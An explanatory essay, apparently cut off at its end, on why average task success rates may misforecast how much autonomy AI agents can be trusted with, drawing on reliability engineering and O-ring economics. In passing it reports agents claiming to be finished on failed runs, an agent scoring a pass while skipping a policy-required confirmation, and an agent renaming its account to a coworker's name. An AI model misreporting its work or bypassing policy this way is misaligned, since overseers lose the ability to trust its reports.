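# Why average task success may misforecast how much autonomy AI agents can be trusted with

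## What average success and autonomy measure

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools over many steps to finish a task without a person directing each step. It may search a database, edit a file or send a message, then choose its next action based on the result. Agents are usually rated by their average success rate, which is the share of attempts that succeed, averaged over all the tasks in a test. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) calls this the dominant approach. Forecasters also use this rate to estimate how much work people will soon be able to hand over to agents. The simplest form of this inference is that an agent that passes 90% of test tasks can do 90% of the work unsupervised.

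An agent's autonomy is how long, and with what power to act, it may work before a person checks the result. Stein, Cihon and colleagues, in *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, score it from the code that runs an agent, looking at how much impact the agent can have and how much oversight it works under. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses records of how long the company's coding agent, Claude Code, works before it stops, how often users let it act without approving each action, and how often they interrupt it. Neither approach uses a success rate, and an agent can have a great deal of autonomy or need approval for every action, however good it is at its job.

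A task is a single job with defined inputs and a defined test of success, such as processing one refund. A step is a unit of work inside a task that can succeed or fail. In an agent's logs, a step is often one round of reading the conversation so far, making a tool call and receiving the result. A workflow is a sequence of steps or tasks whose combined result is what the user needs, such as clearing a morning's support queue so that the refunds, stock records and customer emails all agree at the end.

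### How a benchmark score comes about

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a way of grading each attempt. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on customer service. A language model plays the customer, and the agent has access to a shop's or airline's database and a written policy. In one task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and asks about possible savings on other items. The agent scores one if the bottle's return is the only change to the database and the agent's replies contain the two correct sums of money, and zero otherwise. The benchmark score is the average over all tasks.

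Some graders give partial marks, so a pass rate depends partly on the threshold chosen for a pass. *Claw-Eval* (2026) uses a threshold of 0.75 and reports that its ranking of models by consistent success holds up well when the threshold changes a little, but less well when it changes a lot.

The check that decides whether an agent passed can also be wrong. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent could process a return without asking the customer to confirm, which breaks the shop's policy, and still score 1. Conversely, Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a flight-booking task that Claude Opus 4.5 failed as written because it found a loophole in the policy that served the customer better than the expected answer. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 original airline tasks in τ-bench, after other researchers found errors in the other 24.

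*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports that most researchers run an agent once per task and publish the fraction solved. The paper tested twelve combinations of model, supporting software and sampling setting on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs. Each combination went through the full set ten times, for 60,000 runs in all. A single combination's score varied by between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points depending on which of the ten runs was used. This variation is a problem for anyone comparing two models three points apart, but it is a fairly minor one for forecasting autonomy, and more runs would fix it. The information lost by averaging is a bigger problem, and a more precise average doesn't recover it.

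### What the average leaves out

An average success rate doesn't show which kinds of tasks fail most. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on Thinkingbox, a benchmark of 507 office tasks in retail, travel, car insurance, banking support and consulting. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average, 66.5%, but it passed 81% of attempts in retail and only 50% in travel booking. A travel firm that planned around the average would have expected about a third of its jobs to fail, when half would have.

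Average success also doesn't account for task length. The Thinkingbox tasks take from one to nineteen actions, and each task counts equally towards the score. If success falls as tasks get longer (a relationship that statistical models of time horizons are meant to measure), an average over mostly short tasks will overstate success on long ones.

Pass-or-fail grading also scores every failure as zero. Rabanser and colleagues note that accuracy cannot distinguish a harmless formatting error from the deletion of files. The difference may be small when a person reads each result before using it, since both failures go back for another try, but it could be most of what matters when an agent works unattended.

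Someone also has to notice the failure, and it isn't safe to assume that it will be obvious. Li and colleagues examined 79,853 failed runs by 12 models to see how many would have looked finished to someone who could see only the agent's messages and tool calls. In about 85% of the failed runs, the agent said it was done and asked no further question. In 67%, it had also changed something in the records, and its last tool call had returned no explicit error. The 12 models together failed about two thirds of their runs, so weak models weigh heavily in these figures, and the shares may differ for the best agents.

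Finally, an average over single runs doesn't indicate whether the same task fails every time or a different one fails each day. An invented example shows why this matters.

### Two agents with the same average

Agent A has a 90% chance of success on every task, and each attempt is independent of the others. Agent B always succeeds on 90% of the tasks and never succeeds on the rest. Both score about 90% on one pass through a large test.

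| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 90% | 90% |
| All of 8 attempts at a task succeed (pass^8) | 43% | 90% |
| At least one of 8 attempts succeeds (pass@8) | over 99.99% | 90% |
| Ten tasks drawn at random, all succeed | 35% | 35% |
| Ten tasks chosen from those B can do, all succeed | 35% | 100% |
| One task, with any failure caught and retried once | 99% | 90% |

The second and third rows use the two standard measures for repeated attempts. pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. It comes from code generation, where a program can test many candidate solutions and keep one that works. pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the chance that all k attempts succeed. Yao and colleagues introduced it for work like customer service, where the hundredth customer with the same request should get the same correct treatment as the first. If there are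 N tasks and p_i is the agent's chance of success on task i, then

pass@k = (1/N) × Σ [1 − (1 − p_i)^k]

pass^k = (1/N) × Σ (p_i)^k

With k = 1, both reduce to the average success rate. For agent A, every p_i is 0.9, so pass^8 is 0.9 to the eighth power, or about 43%. For agent B, p_i is 1 on 90% of tasks and 0 on the rest. Raising 1 or 0 to the eighth power doesn't change it, so pass^8 stays at 90%.

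Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, stress that evaluators must compute the measure for each task before averaging. Raising B's average to the eighth power instead would give 43%, less than half the true figure. Anthropic's guide to evaluations illustrates pass^k with an agent that succeeds 75% of the time and so passes three trials in a row about 42% of the time. According to the guide, by ten attempts pass@k approaches 100% and pass^k falls towards zero. Both statements are right for an agent like A, but for an agent like B neither measure would change with the number of attempts.

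A and B are the two extremes. Because raising to a power is convex, uneven chances across tasks can only push pass^k above A's value, and because no p_i exceeds 1, pass^k can never exceed the average. An agent with an average of 90% must therefore have a pass^8 between 43% and 90%, but the average doesn't determine where in that range it falls.

Researchers don't know p_i, so they run each task n times and count the successes, c. The standard estimate of pass^k for that task is the share of all possible groups of k runs in which every run succeeded. This is C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from c. For k = 5, eight successes in ten runs give 56/252, or about 22%. Raising the observed 80% success rate to the fifth power gives about 33%, but Milletarì and Kundu show that this shortcut overestimates pass^k on average.

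If somebody can identify B's good tasks in advance, B can work alone on them while people do the rest. B then does 90% of the work unattended, exactly as originally inferred. A has a one-in-ten chance of failing at every task, so it can't work alone on any task where that risk is too high. Trying a task out beforehand helps with B, because a single trial shows whether B can do the task, whereas a success by A doesn't make its next attempt any less risky.

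If nobody can tell B's good tasks from its bad ones, B loses this advantage on new work. A workflow of ten tasks drawn at random succeeds only if all ten do, which happens about 35% of the time for both agents (0.9^10). But if each agent repeats the same workflow every morning, A will finish on roughly one morning in three, while B will finish either every morning or never.

The last row of the table reverses the comparison by assuming that failures are easy to spot and do no damage before someone spots them. One retry then lifts A to 99%, while B stays at 90% however often it tries. So A benefits from checking and B from people knowing where it works, but an average success rate doesn't measure how much checking or knowledge is available.

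Real agents fall at different points between these extremes. Li and colleagues ran each of the 507 Thinkingbox tasks twenty times per model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra averaged 58.3% and the open-weight model Kimi-K3 averaged 57.4%, a gap well within the margin of error. GPT-6 Astra passed 231 tasks (46%) on all twenty attempts and 147 on none, so about three quarters of the tasks were all or nothing. Kimi-K3 passed 68 tasks (13%) on all twenty attempts and 31 on none, about a fifth of the total. Pass@20, the share of tasks passed at least once in twenty attempts, was 71.0% for GPT-6 Astra and 93.9% for Kimi-K3. GPT-6 Astra looks a good deal like B. Kimi-K3 leans towards A, though a pure A with its average would almost never pass a task twenty times in a row.

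On these numbers, GPT-6 Astra seems the better candidate for unattended work if someone can recognise the 231 tasks without first running each one twenty times. The counts alone don't show whether that is possible. Rabanser and colleagues tested a related ability by asking agents to rate their confidence after each task and checking whether successes got higher ratings than failures. Recent models are generally better at this on τ-bench. On GAIA, a set of more open-ended research and file-handling tasks, there has been no noticeable improvement, and some of the newest models have got worse. Since the agents gave these ratings after the work, the ratings are more useful for deciding which results a person should check than which tasks to hand over.

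### Too high, or too early

Does the average success rate overstate how much autonomy an agent can be trusted with today, and does it lead forecasters to expect that level of autonomy too early?

Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an agent which succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system. That seems right for agent A, which succeeds on 90% of tasks but would finish only 35% of unchecked ten-task workflows. To finish nine in ten of those workflows, A would need to succeed on about 99% of tasks, so its failure rate would have to fall nearly tenfold. That would take a little over three years if failure rates halved every year, or about ten months if they halved every three months. At the faster pace, a forecast based on average success could greatly overstate how much autonomy A can be trusted with today and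 still be less than a year too early.

Rabanser and colleagues offer some direct evidence on timing. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 and found that accuracy climbed while reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely any on GAIA. Their reliability index covers more than the chance that a whole run finishes without a failure that matters. It combines consistency between runs, robustness to faults and rewording, and the quality of the agent's confidence ratings. Part of the consistency score is (2p − 1)², averaged over tasks, where p is the success rate on a task. Agent B scores a perfect 1 on this and A scores 0.64, which seems fair. But an agent that fails every task every time also scores 1, and one that improves from never succeeding on any task to succeeding half the time on each drops to 0. So the index could stay nearly flat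 while the chance of finishing a job rises, and it can't be converted into a delay in months.

Anthropic also found evidence that people grant its models less autonomy than the models can handle. The evaluation group METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. In Anthropic's usage records, only about one in a thousand stretches of uninterrupted work by Claude Code lasted longer than 42 minutes. Anthropic warned that the two figures are not directly comparable, because METR's measures human working time and the other measures how long the agent ran. The 50% success rate is a further difficulty, since few people would leave a five-hour job unchecked if it were as likely to fail as to succeed.

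## Engineering theory of systems in which every step must work

Agent A, with its 90% success rate, finishes only 35% of ten-task workflows because all ten tasks have to go right. Engineers call this kind of arrangement a series system: a system that works only if every one of its parts works. If the parts fail independently, the reliability of the whole, R, is the product of each part's chance of working:

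R = p1 × p2 × … × pn

When all n parts have the same chance p, this becomes p^n.

### A rule from missile engineering

Engineers often call this product rule Lusser's law, after Robert Lusser, who worked on Germany's V-1 missile during the Second World War. *A brief history of reliability* (Høyland and Rausand, 1994) reports that the first ten V-1s all exploded on the launch pad or came down too soon in the English Channel, even though their makers had tried to use high-quality parts. Lusser then derived the rule, which Høyland and Rausand describe as "valid under special assumptions". Other histories give some of the credit to the mathematician Erich Pieruschka. One story is that the V-1's engineers first expected the missile to be as reliable as its weakest component, and then as reliable as its average component. Both estimates were too high, and the one based on the average was further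 off.

American missile engineers were using the same arithmetic by 1952. Carhart (1952), in *Reliability in Guided Missile Systems*, calculated that a missile with 50 components in series, each 99% reliable, would work 60% of the time, and one with 300 such components only 5% of the time. Carhart also calculated that, for no more than 5% of missiles to fail, each of five major components could fail 1% of the time, but each of 50 smaller ones only 0.1% of the time.

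Carhart defined reliability for a given task, operating time and set of conditions. The record of the German V-2 rocket shows why the conditions matter. About 75% of V-2s worked in combat, but only 47% (32 of 68) worked in American tests after the war. Missiles can rarely be recovered after a flight, so engineers had little to examine and established the cause of only six of the 36 failures.

### What the rule demands of each step

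An agent that succeeds at 95% of steps would finish 60% of 10-step jobs, 36% of 20-step jobs and 8% of 50-step jobs. The success rate needed at each step of an n-step job is the nth root of the target rate for the whole job. A 90% chance of finishing 50 steps requires 0.9^(1/50), or about 99.8% per step.

| Target for the whole job | Needed per step, 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
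| 50% | 93.3% | 98.6% | 99.3% |
| 90% | 99.0% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| 99% | 99.9% | 99.98% | 99.99% |

For demanding targets, the acceptable failure rate per step can be approximated by dividing the acceptable failure rate for the whole job by the number of steps. If a 50-step job can fail 10% of the time, each step can fail about 0.2% of the time.

The same arithmetic means that a small improvement in per-step reliability can greatly improve success on a long job. If ε is the chance that a step fails, then (1 − ε)^n is close to e^(−εn) when ε is small, and never above it, as *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) shows. Halving ε therefore roughly doubles the number of steps an agent can complete at the same overall reliability. Going from 95% to 97.5% per step would look like a small gain on a benchmark, but it would raise success on a 20-step job from 36% to 60%.

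### Uneven steps

These figures assume that every step is equally hard. If some steps are harder than others, putting the average success rate into the formula overestimates the job's chance of success, because for a fixed average the product of the rates is largest when they are all equal. A job with ten steps at 95% each succeeds about 60% of the time. If nine steps always succeed and one succeeds half the time, the average is still 95%, but the job succeeds only 50% of the time.

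If ten steps have an average success rate of 95%, the product of their rates is at least 50%. Treating the steps as equally reliable gives 60%, so the error is at most ten percentage points. The error can be larger in longer jobs. Twenty steps averaging 95% give 36% if all are equally reliable, 25% if two succeed half the time and the rest always succeed, and zero if one always fails.

This is consistent with the earlier result that uneven chances across tasks raise pass^k. That measure repeats each task separately, so a hard task lowers only its own score. In a workflow, every run has to get through the hard step.

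The average also has to come from the workflow's own steps. If each workflow were a random draw from a large pool of tasks, easy and hard tasks would balance out. Raising the pool's average to the nth power would then give the right success rate on average, as it did for agent B's ten random tasks. But that estimate would be too high if most workflows shared the same hard step, such as a final payment.

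Benson's *How to reason about agent performance* (2024), a blog post that explains this calculation to people who don't work on agents, uses the average but warns about it in a footnote. It also suggests comparing the required average with the success rate on the hardest subtask, which is good advice because a series system can't be more reliable than its weakest step.

### When failures are not independent

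Two steps are independent if knowing whether one failed tells you nothing about the other. Without this assumption, the step rates only determine a range for R. Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, gives a short proof of the limits:

max(0, 1 − the sum of the steps' failure chances) ≤ R ≤ the lowest step success rate

If each step of a 20-step job fails in five of 100 runs, the job's success rate, R, can be anywhere from 0 to 95%. It is 95% if all the steps fail in the same five runs, and 0 if each step fails in a different five, because every run then contains a failure. If the steps fail independently, R is about 36%.

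The top of that range, 95%, is also the average step success rate, so treating the average as the chance of finishing the job assumes that all the failures fall in the same few runs. If some steps are less reliable than others, the average is higher than the chance of finishing even when the failures coincide this way. In a true series system, the average step success rate can therefore overstate the chance of finishing but never understate it.

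Multiplying the steps' success rates can overestimate or underestimate the success rate of the whole job, but the possible overestimate is smaller when the steps are very reliable. For 50 steps that each succeed 99.8% of the time, the product is 90.5%, and the true rate must lie between 90% and 99.8%. Dependence between steps could therefore raise the rate by about nine points but lower it by only half a point. These limits hold only if the 99.8% was measured in whole runs of the job. Rates from steps tested separately can mislead by much more, because an error in one step can cause errors in later ones.

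#### Common causes

An expired login or a misread instruction can cause many steps to fail in the same run. Failures then cluster in a few runs, and more of the other runs finish. Suppose each step succeeds 99% of the time in nine runs out of ten, but only 59% of the time in the tenth because a tool is broken. The average is still 95%, but the agent finishes 74% of 20-step jobs, about twice the 36% expected if every step had an independent 95% chance of success.

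*Grounded Scaling* (2026) makes this point about failures that cluster by session, and adds that success still falls towards zero as the number of steps grows, unless some sessions are flawless at every step. In the example, even the good runs fail at 1% of steps, so the agent would finish only about 12% of 200-step jobs.

If two steps succeed with probabilities p1 and p2, the chance that both succeed is exactly p1 × p2 plus the covariance of their failures, so positive correlation raises it. Some writers claim the opposite. The blogger marekkowal, in *Compound failure*, warns that correlation will push the overall success rate below the product of the steps' success rates, and *Beyond pass@1* (2026) tries to derive the same claim. The derivation correctly shows that positively correlated errors make the number of errors per run more variable, but it doesn't follow that fewer runs will be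 free of errors, as the paper concludes. For 20 steps that each succeed 95% of the time and always fail together, the true success rate is 95%, while the paper's formula gives less than 0.01%.

The mistaken intuition may come from backup systems, where correlated failures do reduce reliability. Carhart calculated that two guidance systems, each 75% reliable, would together be 94% reliable if either could do the job alone and they failed independently. If whatever disables one always disables the other, the second system adds nothing.

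#### Errors that breed errors

An early mistake can also make later ones more likely, for example when an agent saves a wrong fact and keeps using it. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, cite an older coding agent based on GPT-4, whose file edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% after a failed edit. They caution that task difficulty may explain part of such gaps, since a hard file could cause both the first failure and the next. They give more weight to an experiment in which inserting wrong answers into a model's history lowered its later accuracy.

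When success rates come from testing each step separately from a clean start, errors of this sort can make long runs much less safe than the product of those rates suggests. In a simple model from Wang and colleagues, a clean run has a 3% chance at each step of picking up an error that isn't yet fatal, and a run with such an error has a 5% chance at each step of failing for good. Testing single steps from a clean start would reveal no fatal failures, so the product rule would predict certain success. But if the agent never corrects its errors, only about a tenth of runs will survive 100 steps.

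The tendency of one error to lead to others can make the product of the step rates too optimistic or too pessimistic, depending on where the rates come from. If the first error ruins the job, the errors that follow from it don't change R. But a step rate calculated from complete runs counts those later errors, which lowers the rate and makes the product too low.

Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, found that errors at different steps were linked in runs by four models, which were allowed up to 50 steps. Shared causes and errors that cause later errors would both produce such links, so this finding alone doesn't show whether multiplying the steps' success rates gives too high or too low an estimate of the agent's chance of finishing a job. Testing that would require comparing the product with how often the same agent finishes the same jobs.

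### The "95% per step" calculation

People often argue against trusting agents by inferring directly from a 95% success rate per step that they will fail at most long jobs. In *The Delegation Cliff*, Pan (2026) gives the usual chances of success, 60% for ten steps and 36% for 20, but then describes 50 steps as a coin flip, when the formula gives 8%. Benson errs in the other direction, saying that a 90% chance of completing 100 steps requires a 99.98% success rate per step. The correct figure is 99.89%, which allows about five times as many failures.

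The argument shows that an agent can have an excellent score on single steps and still be a poor choice for a long unattended job, so a high average success rate alone doesn't justify autonomy. But 36% is an estimate for a particular agent only if someone has measured the 95%, counted the 20 steps in the same units, and checked that a single failure ruins the job.

Few people have measured how often the individual steps in an AI agent's work fail. Standard methods for analysing how failures spread through a system take the failure rates of its parts from data sheets, and *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) notes that AI agents don't come with data sheets. *GraphFlow* (2026) is an exception, reporting a measured success rate of 97.08% for calls at the boundaries between parts of a clinical workflow. If calls fail independently, about 86% of five-call workflows and 74% of ten-call workflows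 would succeed. The evaluation didn't track every step from start to finish, so it can't show whether those totals are right. *GraphFlow* mentions missing authorisations at particular clinics as one source of failure. If these were the only source, and every call failed at the affected clinics and none failed elsewhere, about 97% of ten-call workflows would succeed.

It is also difficult to tell which step caused a failure. Wang and colleagues had an AI model read 88 failed runs and mark where the fatal error began, then compared its answers with the steps that human labellers had marked as decisive. The two matched exactly in only 40. The questions were slightly different, and the researchers report checking only 11 of the model's answers by hand, but a disagreement this large makes it hard to count failures by step. Carhart's engineers had a similar problem with the V-2.

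The number of steps is just as uncertain, because it depends on what counts as a step. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a coworker, Alex Turner, where some code was. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and waited 81 turns for a reply. The agent took 98 actions but made only two changes to anything outside itself, the new account name and the misdirected message. If each step has a 95% chance of success, a 98-step job has less than a 1% chance of success and a two-step job has a 90% chance.

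Counting steps from logs adds another bias, because failed attempts make a run longer. Wang and colleagues note that retries can turn a task of 20 operations into one of 80. At a 95% success rate per step, that would cut the predicted success rate for the whole task from 36% to 2%, even if the retries had fixed every problem.

Even with a perfect count of steps, the success rate per step means little unless the size of a step is clear. An agent that succeeds at 95% of steps has about a 36% chance of finishing a 20-step task. If each step is cut in half, the task has 40 steps, and the same chance of finishing requires a rate of about 97.5% per step. An agent that gets 95% of mouse clicks right is therefore far worse than one that completes 95% of refunds, because each refund takes many clicks.

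A safer approach is to calculate the success rate per action from the success rate of whole runs. An agent that finishes half of its 100-action jobs has an effective success rate of 99.3% per action, even if one in 20 of its tool calls returns an error, because it can recover from most of those errors by trying again. This effective rate already accounts for the agent's recoveries and the links between its failures, so it is a reasonable guide to other jobs of about the same length and kind. It would predict success on much longer jobs only if the chance of failure per action stayed constant, an assumption to examine with statistical models of task length.

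Carhart contrasted missiles with piloted aircraft, which have standby components and a copilot. An agent that nobody checks and that cannot test its own results is in much the same position as a missile in flight. A coding agent that runs good tests after every edit is closer to the aircraft, so multiplying the success rates of its first attempts will probably underestimate its reliability.

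## Economic theory of O-ring production and AI chains

Economists also multiply the success rates of steps to work out how much a mistake costs and when it is worth having a person check the work. Their answers differ greatly depending on whether a mistake ruins the product for good or somebody can notice it and try again.

### Kremer's O-ring model

The space shuttle Challenger had thousands of components, and it exploded because cold weather at launch made its O-ring seals malfunction. *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) names an economic model after those seals because it describes work in which a mistake in any one task can destroy much of the product's value.

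In the basic version, a firm's product takes n tasks, with one worker on each. Expected output is

E(y) = k^α × (q1 × q2 × … × qn) × n × B

Here k is the firm's capital, α sets how strongly output responds to capital, and B is what each worker would produce with one unit of capital if every task went perfectly. The bracketed part looks like the formula for a series system, but q has a broader meaning, which is the expected share of the product's full value that remains after a worker has done the task.

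A q of 0.95 could describe a worker who does the task perfectly 95% of the time and otherwise makes the product worthless, one who always takes 5% off its value, or one who does half the jobs perfectly and takes 10% off the other half. If a product needs 20 tasks and the workers' mistakes are independent, it keeps about 36% of its value on average in all three cases. But if any mistake makes the product worthless, about 36% of products are perfect and the rest are worth nothing, while if every worker takes off 5%, every product is worth about 36% of the full price.

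A worker whose mistakes reduce the value of half the jobs by 10% still delivers 95% of the total value, but a benchmark that fails any flawed result would give that worker a score of 50%. When most flaws are small, a strict pass rate understates how useful an agent's unchecked work is.

Because task qualities multiply, good work on one task raises the return to good work on the others. Suppose one task in a ten-task job improves from 0.90 to 0.95. If the other nine are at 0.99, the improvement adds 4.6% of the product's full value, but if they are at 0.80, it adds only 0.7%. Kremer shows that firms with skilled workers will therefore bid the most for another skilled worker, so people of similar skill end up working together. If quality halves in two tasks, such as machine maintenance and accounting, output falls by 75%, and so does the return to skill in every other task. An agent's average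 success rate could therefore rise for some time without adding much finished work, as long as the agent still does a few necessary tasks poorly.

Kremer also lets firms choose how many tasks to take on, assuming that more complex products are worth more per task, up to a point. If B(n) is the value per task, firms add tasks until

−log(q) = B′(n) / B(n)

The left side is roughly the share of value at risk from one more task, and the right side is the proportional gain from making the product more complex. Suppose that value per task grows with the square root of the number of tasks. The best number of tasks is then about 10 when q is 0.95 and about 20 when q is 0.975. In both cases, the product keeps about 60% of its potential value. Someone who measured progress by the share of jobs completed correctly would therefore see none, even though the jobs had doubled in length.

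In a second version of the model, workers do the tasks in order and can spot a spoiled item and stop working on it. Kremer's example is Rembrandt's workshop, where one assistant prepared the canvas, another painted most of a figure, and Rembrandt added the face and hands if the work so far was acceptable. A late mistake wastes more than an early one because it destroys all the work already put into the item, so the most skilled workers do the last stages.

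Consider again a ten-step job in which nine steps always succeed and one succeeds half the time, for an average of 95%. Suppose each step takes an hour and any failure means starting over. The job then takes 11 hours on average if the unreliable step comes first and 20 if it comes last. This difference disappears if the earlier work survives a failure, which is common when an agent works on files and keeps a saved copy. Each failure then wastes only the hour spent on that step, so the job takes 11 hours on average wherever the unreliable step comes.

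### Fixed time and the tasks left to people

*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies Kremer's multiplicative model to a single worker who divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks. When a machine takes over some tasks, the worker has more time for the rest and does them better. Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans gives the example of a lawyer who no longer has to review documents and can take more care over strategy.

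*How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, a blog post that explains the model, takes the quality of manual work to be proportional to the time spent on it. A worker with h hours and productivity a does each of n tasks at quality ah/n, so output is (ah/n)^n. If machines take over k tasks at quality θ, output becomes

θ^k × (ah / (n − k))^(n − k)

The blog post says that output can rise even if the machine's work is slightly worse than the worker's was, but the formula allows it to be much worse. If a machine takes over one task in ten, the other nine each get 11% more time. Those gains multiply, so the machine needs only 39% of the worker's former quality for output to stay the same. But this assumes that quality keeps rising with time. If the worker already does every task at 98% of the best possible quality, more time helps little, and the machine has to reach about 82% of the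 best possible quality.

Gans and Goldfarb also find that firms may need to adopt several tools at once, even if the machines improve smoothly. As an invented example, suppose a job's output is worth 100, automating either of two tasks would raise it by 20%, and each tool costs 21. One tool alone would add only 20, less than it costs, but because the gains multiply, both together would add 44 at a cost of 42. The blog post gives another reason for sudden change. A firm can save a worker's whole wage only by automating the last remaining task, so it has more reason to invest in that task than in any before it.

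Gans and Goldfarb criticize exposure indices, which estimate how much of an occupation's work AI could speed up or take over. They argue that indices that simply add up tasks will overstate how many workers AI displaces, because the remaining tasks can become more valuable. They think forecasters should look at bottlenecks, and at how automation changes the time people spend on them, instead of average exposure.

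People often read both exposure and success as the share of a job that AI can take over, but the two are different. Gans points out that two occupations with the same average exposure can look very different depending on whether a few tasks or the whole job is exposed. The model is less helpful on how long an agent can work before someone checks it, because a machine in the model delivers a fixed quality, so there are no failed attempts to catch.

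### One check at the end of a chain

Kremer assumes that quantity can't replace quality in making a product, so two mediocre chefs can't make up for one good one. This assumption often fails for AI, because a person can easily reject a bad result and ask for another. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) model this process in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*.

In their model, a firm has to complete a fixed sequence of steps. A person can do each step by hand, or have AI do it and check the result. AI can also do several consecutive steps while the person checks only the last output, which they call an AI chain. For example, a data scientist might define a business question and ask AI for a report. The AI finds the data, runs the analysis and writes a draft, which the data scientist checks before presenting the findings.

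The expected cost of a chain in human time is

t / (q1 × q2 × … × qm)

where t is the time needed to prompt the AI and check the last step's output once, and the q's are the AI's success rates on the m steps. In this model, q is simply the chance that a step succeeds. The person repeats the whole chain until the result is good, so a chain that succeeds one time in four takes four attempts on average. Adding a step to the start of the chain makes failure more likely but doesn't make each check any longer.

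Demirer and colleagues illustrate this with three steps. The last column below shows the expected cost of having AI do that step alone, which is the cost of one checked attempt divided by the success rate.

| | Cost by hand | Cost of one checked AI attempt | AI success rate | Expected AI cost, checked alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 25 | 25 | 95% | 26.3 |
| Step 2 | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | 11.7 |
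| Step 3 | 8 | 4 | 90% | 4.4 |

If each step is considered separately, steps 1 and 2 are cheaper by hand and step 3 is cheaper with AI, for a total cost of 35.4. If AI does all three and the person checks only the end, the chance of success is 0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9, or about 26%. The person then needs 3.9 attempts on average at a cost of 4 each, for a total of 15.6. This is the cheapest possible arrangement, even though about three in four attempts fail.

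Most of the saving comes from step 1. It costs 25 to do by hand and 25 to check, but the AI nearly always gets it right, so the chain avoids a large cost at little risk. Step 2 is a poor candidate for AI, and the chain includes it only because it lies between step 1 and an output that costs little to check. If the person did step 1 by hand and left steps 2 and 3 to a chain, the total cost would be 39.8, slightly more than doing everything by hand.

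The AI's average success rate over the three steps is 72%, which greatly overstates its 26% chance of finishing all three. But it would also be a mistake to conclude from the 26% that the AI shouldn't attempt the three steps without supervision, because the person would then spend more than twice as much time on the work. Failures do little harm here because the person always detects them and loses only the time spent on the attempt.

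#### What the result depends on

The example assumes that a check costing 4 will reveal any mistake in step 1, even though checking step 1 directly costs 25. This is plausible for a program that either runs correctly or doesn't, but less so for the data scientist's report, which could look fine and still rest on the wrong data. If the person had to check all three steps after every attempt, the chain would cost 127. Demirer and colleagues note that chains can still be worthwhile when each added step makes checks somewhat longer, as long as the extra checking costs less than handling that step separately.

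In this model, the person also never accepts a bad result. When most attempts fail, even a fairly good check lets through a lot of errors. If the check missed one bad result in 20, about 13% of the results accepted from this chain would be wrong.

The model also treats each attempt as independent, as with agent A. If the chain behaved like agent B, it would work every time on 26% of jobs and never on the rest, so retrying a failed job would be pointless. A person who tried the chain once and did the failed jobs by hand would spend 33 units on average, only slightly less than 35.4. A chain could easily behave this way in practice, since GPT-6 Astra's results on Thinkingbox were mostly all or nothing.

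Finally, the example assumes that failed attempts do no damage and that running the AI again is free. Demirer and colleagues justify the second assumption by pointing to flat-rate subscriptions. If each failure also does harm beyond the person's lost time, such as a wrong email that needs an apology, the person should go back to doing steps 1 and 2 by hand once that harm exceeds about 7.5 units, or roughly two checks.

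Demirer and colleagues also consider the long run, in which firms can redraw jobs and pay only for the skills each job needs. A chain then needs only someone who can check its last output. They don't predict whether jobs will become broader or narrower, because AI reduces both the cost of combining tasks and the cost of handing work over. The model doesn't account for the possibility that someone who has never done the earlier steps is worse at noticing mistakes in them.

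### Thresholds and the order of steps

Because firms choose between whole arrangements, a gradual improvement in AI can suddenly change how much it does alone. Demirer and colleagues show this with two steps that have the same costs as steps 2 and 3 above. They represent the AI's general quality with a single number, α, and set its success rate at α on the easy step and α^11 on the hard one.

While α is below 0.5, the person does both steps by hand. From 0.5 to about 0.92, the AI does the easy step and the person checks it. Above that, the AI does both steps in a chain, with one check at the end. Over the middle range, the AI's average success rate on the two steps rises from 25% to 67%, but its share of the work stays the same. A forecaster who saw this might reasonably conclude that higher scores don't lead to more autonomy, even though the AI takes on both steps once α passes about 0.92.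 When the firm switches to the chain, it succeeds only about 39% of the time, but the benefit of a further small improvement in the AI becomes nearly 30 times as large.

The order of the steps matters too. Another example from Demirer and colleagues has two easy steps and two hard ones. Each easy step costs 8 by hand or 6 per checked AI attempt, and the AI succeeds 70% of the time. The hard steps have the same numbers as step 2 above. An easy step done alone with AI costs 8.6 on average, slightly more than by hand. If easy and hard steps alternate, chaining AI steps doesn't lower the cost, so the person does everything for a total of 28. If the two easy steps come first, the AI can do both with a single check for 12.2, and the total falls to 24.2. Reordering the steps therefore raises the AI's share of them from none to half, even though its average success rate stays at 50%.

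Demirer and colleagues turn this into a fragmentation index, which measures how scattered the steps suited to AI are. If every check costs one unit and no step costs less than that by hand, the order of steps affects the index only through the sum

q1q2 + q2q3 + … + q(m−1)qm

The sum is larger when reliable steps are next to each other, and a larger sum means less fragmentation. It is 0.63 for the alternating order above and 0.79 when the easy steps are together. Demirer and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, the index is between 0.25 and 1.25 times the firm's lowest possible cost. This range is wide, so the index is only a rough guide to how much AI will save.

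### Tests on data about real jobs

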